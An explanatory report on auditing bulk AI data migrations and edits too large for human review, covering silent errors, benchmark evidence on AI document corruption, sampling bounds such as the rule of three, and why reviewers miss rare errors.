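# Auditing bulk AI data transformations too large for human review

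## What a bulk transformation is and what counts as a silent error

A bulk transformation is a change to a body of records or code too large for people to read in full afterwards. Companies made such changes long before AI, usually with handwritten conversion scripts. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps, now do much of this work and produce output faster than people can check it. Auditing a bulk transformation means finding out how much of the output is wrong without reading all of it. The main difficulty is the silent error, which is a wrong output that looks normal and raises no failure, warning or flag.

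Bulk transformations include rewriting records, moving databases, and porting or refactoring code. Modern Retail (2024) reported that Walmart used several language models to write or improve over 850 million items of data in its product catalogue. *Running out of runway* (Ortman and Oh, 2026) describes how the software company Temporal moved its cloud service's usage and billing data to the ClickHouse database. *We need to talk about migrations with AI* (by the newsletter writer Gergely) reports that two engineers at Uber used AI to move 600,000 unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) to a newer testing framework, changing 1.25 million lines in four months.

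### Two ways of doing the work

An audit counts and checks units, which may be records, fields, files or functions. An AI can rewrite the units itself, one record or file at a time, or write a program that converts them all. The survey *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (2025) contrasts models that generate the converted data directly with DataMorpher, a system that generates code and runs it. Tools for cleaning tables divide in much the same way. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) lists one that makes repeated passes over its own repairs and another, TabClean, that generates cleaning programs.

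*TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the appeal of using a program with the example of a table of flight times, where 730, 7:30 and 07:30 AM should all become 07:30. A model that works through the cells itself has to start again with every new batch, and the computation needed grows with the table. In TabClean, the model is given a small sample that people have already corrected, writes a Python program and tests it on that sample. The program then runs over the whole table without the model. Each step in the program has a guard, a condition that a value must meet before the program may change it.

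These ways of working tend to produce different kinds of silent error. A model that rewrites ten thousand notes handles each one separately, so it may get one wrong and the next right. An isolated error is a silent error of this kind, which affects one unit independently of the others. A program treats every value that meets its condition the same way. If the condition or the conversion is wrong, the result is a systematic error, a silent error caused by one wrong rule that affects every unit the rule applies to.

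This is only a tendency. A model working record by record can repeat a bad habit, such as expanding one abbreviation wrongly, thousands of times. Much current work also mixes the two. In the code-porting method that Anthropic describes, which it used on the JavaScript runtime Bun, agents translate files one at a time but follow a shared rulebook, so one bad entry can cause errors in every file it applies to. Google used another mixture to widen the ID numbers in its advertising code from 32 to 64 bits. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, report that Google relied mostly on conventional search tools and filters to find the places to change, and used a model to make the edits, which varied too much for fixed rules. In most cases an engineer had to revert at least some of the model's edits.

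An auditor should choose checks based on the kind of error expected. Finding one isolated error doesn't help the auditor find the next, so the auditor has to examine many units or run some test on all of them, and each discovery repairs one unit. With a systematic error, a single bad record can reveal the faulty rule, and correcting that rule corrects thousands of records. When reviewers keep finding the same mistake, Anthropic's engineers add a sentence to the rulebook and regenerate the batch. An auditor can also read a conversion program, since it is far shorter than the data, but there is no such program when a model has rewritten each unit itself. Systematic errors often cluster in one part of the data, such as a rare format or the records of an old branch office, and an auditor who checks only the other parts will miss them.

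### Gene names that became dates

A well-documented systematic error predates language models. Spreadsheet programs convert text that looks like a date into a date, including some gene symbols. In *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004), Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues reported that Microsoft Excel changed DEC1, a tumour suppressor gene, to 1-DEC, and that at least 30 gene names could be converted in the same way. They noticed only because their software kept returning some names as "unknown". The original name could not be recovered from the converted cell, and they judged human proofreading impractical for files with tens of thousands of genes. By then the errors had reached LocusLink, a carefully curated public database.

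Gene name errors remained common after they were publicized. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, screened the supplementary files of 18 journals and found converted names in 704 of the 3,597 papers that came with Excel gene lists, or 19.6%. Some errors were in the first few lines of a file, where any reader would have seen them. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else identified the gene, so readers could not recover the correct name from the file alone. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, searched a wider set of journals and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 30.9%. The yearly share changed little between 2014 and 2020.

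Users often didn't know that Excel was converting gene names to dates, according to *The importance of being the HGNC*. The HGNC, the committee that names human genes, eventually renamed 27 of them to avoid the conversion, so that MARCH1 became MARCHF1. The previous names persist in old files and habits, though, and *Gene Updater* still found date errors in 28 of 81 gene files that journals published in June 2022. In 2023, nearly two decades after the first warning, Microsoft added an option to turn the conversion off (Gizmodo, *Microsoft fixes Excel feature that forced scientists to rename human genes*, 2023).

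### The quantities in an audit

The error rate is the share of units that are wrong after the transformation, and it depends heavily on the choice of unit. Ziemann and colleagues counted 704 faulty papers and 23,861 converted gene names. Because most names in a long list are safe from conversion, the error rate is far lower per name than per paper.

Sensitivity is the chance that a check or reviewer notices an error in a unit it examines. Spreadsheets store dates internally as five-digit numbers, and a gene name can end up as one. When Abeysooriya and colleagues included such numbers in their survey of gene name errors, the numbers accounted for 340 of 2,160 faulty files, or 15.7%. A scan that looks only for entries written as dates has a sensitivity of zero for those errors, however many files it covers.

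The escape rate is the share of errors that remain after all checks have run. If a single check with sensitivity *s* covers a random fraction *c* of the units, and every error it finds is corrected, the expected escape rate is 1 − *cs*. With *N* units and an error rate of *p*, about *Np*(1 − *cs*) errors remain in the data. For example, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors in the units they read, but reads only 1% of the units, leaves 99.1% of all errors in place.

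Measuring any of these quantities requires an oracle, which is whatever is used to decide whether an output is right, such as the old program, a specification or an expert. For the gene lists, the final oracle was Abeysooriya and colleagues, who opened every suspect file by hand and cleared 34 papers that their software had wrongly flagged.

### Loud failures, inherited defects and disputed specifications

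Some faults in a bulk transformation are not silent errors, and an audit that mixes them together will produce a meaningless count.

A loud failure stops the work or leaves a mark, as when a program crashes or a database rejects a record. Skipped records are harder to classify. Wix Engineering's *5 Billion Records, 10 Terabytes, Four Weeks* describes three options when a record will not convert: stop everything until a person fixes the problem, log the failure and continue, or move the record to a separate queue for repair. If the pipeline logs the failure and continues, the run finishes on time, but the new database is missing a record, such as a customer's. This counts as a loud failure because it appears in the log, but anyone who checks only the finished database is as likely to miss it as a silent error. Classifying it as loud is therefore useful only if someone works through the log.

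In the opposite case, at Temporal, a rewritten query compiled, passed its tests and returned negative usage totals for the largest accounts because the sums had overflowed a 64-bit integer. A negative total is obviously wrong, but the database raised no error, so the mistake was silent until the engineers compared the new system's results with the old one's. *Using coding agents on a migration* (Oh and Ortman, 2026) reports that the team used coding agents heavily but that its saved prompts cover very little of the newly written code, so it is unclear whether a person or an agent wrote the query.

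An inherited defect is an error that was in the source before the transformation began. For example, Wix's engineers found a birth date in the year 19,653 in one of their old databases. If the instruction is to copy the data, a faithful copy of that date is correct. But if the new system rejects impossible dates, a model instructed to produce a valid record might write 1965. The record would look normal, but the year would be a guess. That counts as a silent error of the transformation even though it started from bad data, and it is arguably worse than the original defect, which anyone could see. The auditor has to compare the output with the source and the instructions. Whether the source was accurate is a separate question.

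Sometimes the old and new versions differ and nobody has decided whether the difference is an error. At Temporal, queries about recent usage returned more data from the new database than from the old one. The engineers checked for duplicate entries and faulty sums before concluding that the extra rows were fresher data, available because the new system did not have to wait for a scheduled batch job. Fresher data was an aim of the move, so they reclassified the difference as expected. Mike Krieger of Anthropic, who ported a Python codebase to TypeScript, treated any change in behaviour as a bug to fix. By that standard, Temporal's fresher totals would have been errors. Both positions are reasonable for the work involved, but they use different oracles, or rules for judging whether output is correct, and an error rate is undefined until someone writes down which one applies.

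### The bank example

We use an invented case to compare different checks on the same faults. A bank moves 10,000,000 customer records to a new database, and the unit is the record. An AI agent writes a program to convert structured fields such as birth dates, while a model rewrites the free-text notes one by one. The oracle is the old record, read together with the bank's instructions. Three silent faults end up in the new database.

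| Fault | What went wrong | Wrong records | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A digit changed in a free-text note that a model rewrote | 200 | Isolated |
| B | A rule read month-first birth dates as day-first | 3,000, all among the 60,000 records of closed branches | Systematic |
| C | Balances swapped between 20 pairs of accounts | 40 | Isolated, but in pairs |
| Total | | 3,240 of 10,000,000 (0.0324%) | |

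In fault A, a note that a customer will repay 450 a month might now read 480. The sentence is still fluent and the amount is plausible.

Fault B comes from branches that wrote the month first. The rule stores 03/04/1961, which meant 4 March, as 3 April. A date such as 03/25/1961 cannot be read day-first, so the program falls back on the month-first reading, which is correct. No conversion fails, and every wrong date is still a valid date. This fault affects 5% of records in the closed branches and none elsewhere.

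Fault C swaps the balances of two accounts. Each balance is real but belongs to someone else, and the bank's total is unchanged. Each account belongs to a different customer record, so one swap corrupts two records. No record has more than one fault, so 3,240 records are faulty in total, or about one in 3,086.

Reading every record at two minutes each would take 20 million minutes, or about 333,000 hours, which is roughly 185 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year. Readers who caught 90% of the wrong records would still miss 324. Even 90% is a generous estimate for readers who see only the new version, because 3 April looks as plausible as the correct date of 4 March, and so does a balance that belongs to someone else.

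### Output has already outgrown review

Even software developers, who have long reviewed each other's work, no longer read all of it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose management had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews) grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

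The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which He and colleagues rightly read as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about silent errors, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss defects and incidents. The company was unusually keen on AI and was doing ordinary development, with a median pull request of 61 lines at the end of the period.

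Bulk transformations are much larger than that. The 1.25 million lines changed in Uber's migration would fill about 20,000 pull requests of median size. Walmart's chief executive, Doug McMillon, said the catalogue work would have needed nearly 100 times the current headcount without generative AI. Even if checking an entry took a tenth as long as writing one, checking them all on the same schedule would need about ten times the current headcount.

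## How often AI introduces silent errors

How much checking a bulk transformation needs depends on how often the AI makes errors that nobody notices. Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests, where researchers can establish the right answer. The broadest is DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from Microsoft Research. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses it to measure how much of a document remains intact after a language model makes a long series of edits.

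### How DELEGATE-52 works

The benchmark contains 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, Python code, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), several editing tasks, and distractors, which are related files that the model doesn't need.

Grading an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing thousands of these by hand would be expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using pairs of edits that cancel out. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If both edits are correct, the result matches the original. Ten round trips in a row make a workflow of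 20 edits.

For each field, a program breaks the original and final documents into parts, such as ledger entries or ingredients, and scores how similar the two documents are. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect. An AI judge was a poor substitute for these programs because it tended to give high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

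The method measures how well content survives, which differs slightly from how well the model did each task. A model that carries out only part of the first edit has less to undo in the second. Laban and colleagues estimate that this happened in about one step in six, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### Results after 20 edits

All 19 models damaged the documents. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost about 25% of the content on average after 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. Early scores predicted later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but finished 16 points apart.

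Results also depended heavily on the field. Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits. In Python, 17 of the 19 models met that standard, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. In a separate analysis of single round trips by GPT 5.2, repetitive and heavily structured files scored higher than ordinary prose. Science and engineering files averaged 97.3% and everyday documents 89.9%. Structured records, a category that includes accounting ledgers, averaged only 91.5%, so a regular format does not guarantee a high score.

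Scores were lower on longer documents. Laban and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 versions of the same documents cut to different lengths. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4% on versions of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Removing distractors also raised GPT 5.4's final score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%, and three other GPT models gained between 3 and 8 points.

When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for running code and for reading and writing files, the final scores fell by 6 points on average, and by 3 for GPT 5.4. The models had to process more text when they used tools, and they often rewrote whole files even though running code can change one line without retyping the rest. The benchmark leaves out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the result has little bearing on conversions done by a program that the model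 writes, as with the bank's birth dates.

### A few large failures cause most of the damage

In individual runs, many round trips returned the document almost intact, and then a single one lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more. Averaging the scores makes this damage look gradual. Laban and colleagues call a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points a critical failure. Critical failures caused 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and an even larger share for every other model. The stronger models did better mainly because they had fewer critical failures and had them later.

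| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

A handful of good documents is weak evidence that the rest are good. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of first round trips, so an auditor who opened five of those documents at random would have about a 71% chance of seeing no critical failure. A badly damaged document is easier to recognise than one with a single wrong digit, but only if the auditor opens it and has the original to compare it with.

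The pattern also affects how an auditor should count errors. If the auditor counts ledger entries rather than whole ledgers, one critical failure can produce dozens of wrong entries in the same file. Those errors share a cause, even though no faulty rule connects them to errors in other files.

### Deletion and corruption

A model can damage a document by dropping content or by altering it. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting the items in each document, such as ledger entries, before and after the model processed it. They attributed the share of missing items to deletion and the rest of the loss to corruption. For example, if a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 70%, 10 points of the loss are deletion and 20 are corruption.

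Deletion made up 70–73% of the damage for the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where corruption accounted for the rest. The gap was narrower when Laban and colleagues sorted individual failures by type, with deletions ranging from 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43% for GPT 4o.

Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger model, appears to have deleted far less content than GPT 4o but corrupted only somewhat less. GPT 4o lost about 85 points over 20 edits, roughly 60 from deletion and 25 from corruption. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 27 points, roughly 7 from deletion and 20 from corruption. The comparison is rough because the breakdown covers only 38 of the 52 fields, and a model that deletes most of a document leaves less to corrupt.

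This progress is awkward for an auditor because deletions are easier to find than corruptions. A computer can quickly count the records before and after a migration of any size. But the count stays the same when a repayment of 450 becomes 480, or when a model drops one entry and invents another. All three faults in the bank example are corruptions, so the new database has exactly 10 million records and passes the count.

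### Newer models and office files

In Laban and colleagues' tests, the final score rose from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4. The best models have probably improved further since then, but no DELEGATE-52 results for later models appear to be public, though related tests offer some evidence.

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested three AI products on changes to spreadsheets, slides and text documents. One was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol. On 50 easy tasks, Codex made the requested change correctly every time, but in eight spreadsheets it also made a hidden worksheet visible. That may be harmless, or it may expose something the owner hid on purpose. An auditor who checks only the requested cells would miss the change in all eight spreadsheets.

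Each of the 50 hard tasks required the products to carry a change through a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a document, and no product fully passed any of them. Codex returned files that opened in 49 of the tasks. Automatic checks found unrequested changes to the document's text in all 49 and to the spreadsheet in 35. These figures may be too high, since the checks can reject acceptable alternatives and no independent reviewer has confirmed the figures.

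Wu and Wu also describe a subtler fault in another product, WorkBuddy. According to its operator, WorkBuddy replaced a formula that calculated an average with the resulting number. Comparing values before and after would not reveal the change, because the number stays correct until the underlying data change.

Older models made unrequested changes too. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on fixing the formatting of one object in a Word document. When Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document, it left everything else intact in 89.6% of cases. In the other 10.4%, the checks found changes elsewhere in the file, such as altered text or formatting that spread to unrelated objects.

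Models can also change too little. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether a model that changes one fact in a scientific manuscript also updates the statements that depend on it. The best system missed about 30% of the harder cases, where the dependent statement did not repeat the fact explicitly. Counting records doesn't catch these errors either, because nothing is missing and the outdated sentence is an exact copy of the original.

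### Rates for records and tables

Many bulk transformations work on short records rather than long documents, but fewer studies measure errors on short records. The transcription of old election tables is a useful case because the results can be checked against independent official returns. In *TableVision*, Zhou and Snyder (2026) tested their transcription system on 2,201 columns of Wisconsin election data and estimated 1.1 defects per 1,000 cells for general elections.

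Some of those defects were already in the printed books. The system checks each column against its printed total, and 159 columns failed. In 118 of them, two readings confirmed that the copy matched the page and the printed arithmetic was wrong. These are inherited defects by the definitions used for the bank, so the machine's own error rate was lower than 1.1 per 1,000. Among the columns that passed, 933 of the 934 sums that Zhou and Snyder could test matched official returns.

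A low error rate per field can still mean many faulty records. If a record has *R* fields and each is wrong with probability *θ*, independently of the others, the chance that the record contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *θ*)^*R*. At 1.1 errors per 1,000 fields, about 2.2% of records with 20 fields would contain an error.

Zhou and Snyder also found that software can read a number correctly but put it in the wrong place, the same sort of error as the bank's swapped balances. On clean pages, the best open-source reader reproduced 99.0% of the digits but placed only 83.7% of the numbers in the right row and column.

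Language models may also replace what a record contains with what they memorized in training. *Cleaning or Recalling?* tested this by assigning the wrong directors to well-known films. Four commercial models, asked to clean the table under an ordinary prompt, changed 68–100% of these entries towards the real director. When told to rely on the evidence in the table, they changed 0–40%. Such errors are hard for a reviewer to spot because the new value is factually correct, even though it no longer matches the original record.

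Models are also more accurate on familiar data. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right year for 91% of faulty entries about real films. When the researchers gave the films invented names but left the candidate years unchanged, it was right for only 18%. A bank's customers are mostly unknown to the model, so a good score on famous films is weak evidence of its accuracy on their records.

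Errors in the reference data used for scoring can also distort the measured rates. In one widely used table of biomedical articles, a spreadsheet turned some values into dates, much as spreadsheets have done to gene names, and the supposedly correct version contains these errors too. The cleaning tool TabClean received credit for 461 repairs on this table, but 434 of them only reproduced the reference version's date conversion. A repair that restored a journal's true identification number received no credit.

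### How far the figures apply to a migration

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human intervention between steps. It reports a loss of roughly 19–34% over 20 edits for strong models, and below 1% for Python. It also cautions that the experiment's simple tools do not represent production systems, which can add verification loops and domain-specific software. This objection is fair, but the note does not report how much these additions help.

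*A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) compares three ways of running Claude models to convert legislative documents to XML, a structured text format. Scores varied most when a single agent kept all its work in one long context. The group of documents with very low scores disappeared only with a full pipeline, in which several agents passed saved results to each other and could resume after a failure. If critical failures cause most of the damage, preventing them matters more than slightly raising the average score.

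A migration also differs from DELEGATE-52 in ways that should reduce errors. It usually converts each record once, so the three best models' loss of 3–6% after two edits is a closer guide than the loss after 20. Most customer notes are much shorter than the test documents. The task also stays the same from record to record, whereas varying the tasks caused much of the loss in the benchmark. When Laban and colleagues repeated a single pair of edits on each document, GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the tasks varied.

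However, even the loss after two edits measures how much two documents differ, not how often errors occur, so a loss of 3% could mean slight damage to every document or severe damage to a few. The strong Python results are also hard to extrapolate to a million-line port to another language, because the test files were short and the task was different.

No company appears to have published the rate of silent errors in a production migration, measured against an independent oracle. Google's report that engineers usually had to revert some of the model's edits comes closer than most, but engineers revert only the errors they notice. The bank's figure of 200 wrong notes, or one in 50,000, is therefore an assumption, and it is low compared with the error rates in these tests. At Zhou and Snyder's estimate of 1.1 defects per 1,000 cells, 10 million notes would contain about 11,000 errors.

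## What a clean random sample proves

Since no published error rate fits its migration, the bank has to measure its own. The simplest way is to have people compare a random sample of the new records with the old versions. The bank can estimate the total number of errors from the ones they find, but if they find none, it still has to work out how many a sample of that size could have missed.

### The chance of seeing an error

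Suppose a share *p* of all units is wrong. A unit drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* units drawn independently are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A sample of 3,000 bank records takes 100 hours to read at two minutes each. It has about a 6% chance of including a record with fault A (the 200 altered notes), 59% for fault B (the 3,000 wrong birth dates) and 1% for fault C (the 40 records with swapped balances). Together the faults affect about one record in 3,086, so the sample contains no faulty record about 38% of the time.

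Fault B is the easiest to find in a random sample only because it affects the most records. All the wrong dates are in the closed branches, but a sample of 3,000 includes only about 18 records from those branches. Sampling those branches more heavily would help, provided the auditor has a reason to suspect them.

### The rule of three

An auditor doesn't know *p*, so the formula is more useful in reverse. The usual approach is to find the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

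(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* clean units. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when a report lists no complications. They give the formula for samples larger than 30. For a sample of 30, it gives 10%, compared with an exact answer of 9.5%.

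For the bank, a sample of 3,000 clean records gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate, or 10,000 faulty records. The true number, 3,240, is well below that. The table shows how the bound falls as the sample grows, assuming reviewers notice every error. The last column gives the chance that a sample of that size contains none of the bank's faulty records.

| Clean records | Upper bound on wrong records | Reading time | Chance of a clean sample |
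|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100,000 | 10 hours | 91% |
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 100 hours | 38% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 hours | Under 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 100 | 10,000 hours | Practically zero |

Showing that at most 100 records are wrong would require a clean sample of 300,000, which would take one person 10,000 hours, or more than five years of work, to review. A sample that size from the bank's database would contain about 97 faulty records. Even if only 10 records in the whole database were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 26% of the time. A single error in a sample of 3,000 raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, or 15,800 wrong records in the database. An auditor who corrects that record and then counts the sample as clean will understate the bound.

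### Samples that cover much of the data

The formula assumes the draws are independent, as if the auditor put each record back before drawing the next. Auditors don't read the same record twice, so each correct record they remove makes the next one slightly more likely to be wrong. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution to find the share of possible samples that contain no wrong records.

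The difference is negligible when the sample is a small share of the data. To show that at most 100 of the bank's records are wrong, the exact method requires about 295,000 clean records instead of 300,000. The difference matters more for small batches. If an auditor reads 100 records from a batch of 200 and finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of six wrong records in the batch, while the exact method gives four.

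The size of the dataset also matters when even one error is too many. To have a 95% chance of catching a single wrong record among 10 million, the auditor must read 9.5 million. The rule of three, which ignores the dataset's size, would require a sample of 30 million, three times the number of records.

When a sample is a small fraction of the database, the size of the database hardly affects the upper bound on the error rate. A clean sample of 3,000 records gives an upper bound of 0.1% whether the database holds one million records or 100 million. But that allows for up to 1,000 wrong records in the smaller database and up to 100,000 in the larger.

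### What the 95% means

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If more than 10,000 of the bank's records were wrong, fewer than 5% of random samples of 3,000 would be clean. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that fewer than 10,000 are wrong. To calculate that probability, the auditor would need a prior, an estimate of how likely different error rates are, made before seeing the sample.

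*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using an informative prior, and warns that cautious upper bounds can mislead people who use them in later decisions. For example, suppose the bank compares two conversion tools after checking 300 records from the first and 3,000 from the second and finding no errors in either sample. The upper bound for the first tool is ten times higher, but only because the bank tested it less. However, someone has to defend the choice of prior, and good evidence on silent errors in migrations is scarce.

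*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding bounds together also exaggerates the risk. If the bank divides its records into ten equal regions and reads 300 clean records from each, the bound for each region is 1%, or 10,000 wrong records. Adding the ten bounds gives 100,000 wrong records, whereas treating the 3,000 records as one sample gives 10,000.

### Reviewers miss some of the errors they read

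All of these figures are correct only if reviewers notice every error in the records they read. If they notice only a fraction *s* of errors (their sensitivity), they find an error in a randomly chosen record with probability *ps*, and the upper bound becomes 3/(*ns*). At a sensitivity of 0.7, the upper bound for the bank's 3,000 clean records rises from 10,000 wrong records to about 14,300. The bank's reviewers would also be more likely to find nothing, doing so 51% of the time instead of 38%.

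A sensitivity of 0.7 may be optimistic. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, tested two ways of checking data that operators had typed from 560 forms for a Japanese register of kidney transplants. Having one person read the typed data aloud while another compared it with the form caught 59.5% of errors when a different operator from the original typist did the check, and 39.9% when the same operator did. Typing the forms a second time and comparing the two versions caught 88.3% with a different operator and 69.0% with the same one.

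The register had errors in 358 of 104,720 fields, or 0.34%. The share of the bank's records that are faulty is about a tenth of that, so the bank's reviewers would see errors much less often. A large body of research suggests that this would make them more likely to miss each one.

### Experiments on rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. Earlier research had found something similar with signals that appeared only briefly, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A record on a reviewer's screen stays in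 view in the same way.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on specialists at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers remained at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half of the cases had cancer. They missed far fewer cancers than the practice had in its normal work, and all six found seven of the 15 it had missed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew the second session was a study.

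*The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) studied much rarer targets, using millions of trials from a phone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Detection fell roughly in line with the logarithm of an item's frequency. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. All three of the bank's faults occur less than 0.15% of the time.

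| Experiment | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner: targets in luggage-like displays | 7% (in 50% of displays) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Evans and colleagues: cancers in mammograms | 12% (in 50% of cases) | 30% (in about 1%) |
| Mitroff and Biggs: illegal items in a phone game | 8% (items above 1%) | 73% (items below 0.15%) |

If rarity does lower sensitivity, better AI makes each remaining error harder to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying very accurate output can therefore take more work as accuracy improves.

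### How far the effect applies to records and code

Some of the misses in these experiments may come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people look for tools among other objects. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 4% and 10%, respectively. Many participants had evidently seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit.

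People in that experiment took under three seconds per display on average. Radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a laboratory study that found that rarity had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Evans and colleagues reply that the study's measure of accuracy could stay the same even if the radiologists became less willing to report a suspicious case. The radiologists in their own study were doing their normal work and still missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare. The bank's reviewers have two minutes per record, so they are closer to radiologists than to the people in the experiment.

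*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The equivalent in an audit would be a reviewer who notices an odd date and decides it is probably fine.

The size of the effect in auditing is uncertain. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right, and auditors seldom get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead counted more borderline cases as targets. A code reviewer who did this would start flagging harmless differences. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

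Research on people supervising AI agents is closer to auditing, though it doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often felt highly confident after missing a silent defect. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an obvious error makes people more careful only briefly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when reading an agent's list of steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

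### Attempts to raise sensitivity

Many remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at. Its experiments had more success with probes, which are extra displays with known targets. Adding 50 probes to a block of 250 ordinary displays reduced misses, but mostly for targets that resembled the probes. Planting wrong digits among the bank's records might therefore help reviewers notice fault A without helping them notice swapped balances. Planted errors are also a way to measure reviewers' sensitivity, whether or not they improve it.

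Another remedy is to have two people read each record. If each catches 70% of the errors and they miss errors independently, together they catch 91%. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) argues that reviewers who see the same low rate of errors can develop the same bias and miss the same cases. A second reader who missed all the same errors as the first would add nothing. Becker and colleagues report mixed results for double reading in search experiments.

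### From a clean sample to clean data

A dataset can contain 10,000 wrong records and still yield a clean random sample of 3,000, so a clean sample doesn't prove that the data are clean. Even the weaker conclusion that the migration is good enough to accept depends on several assumptions that are often false.

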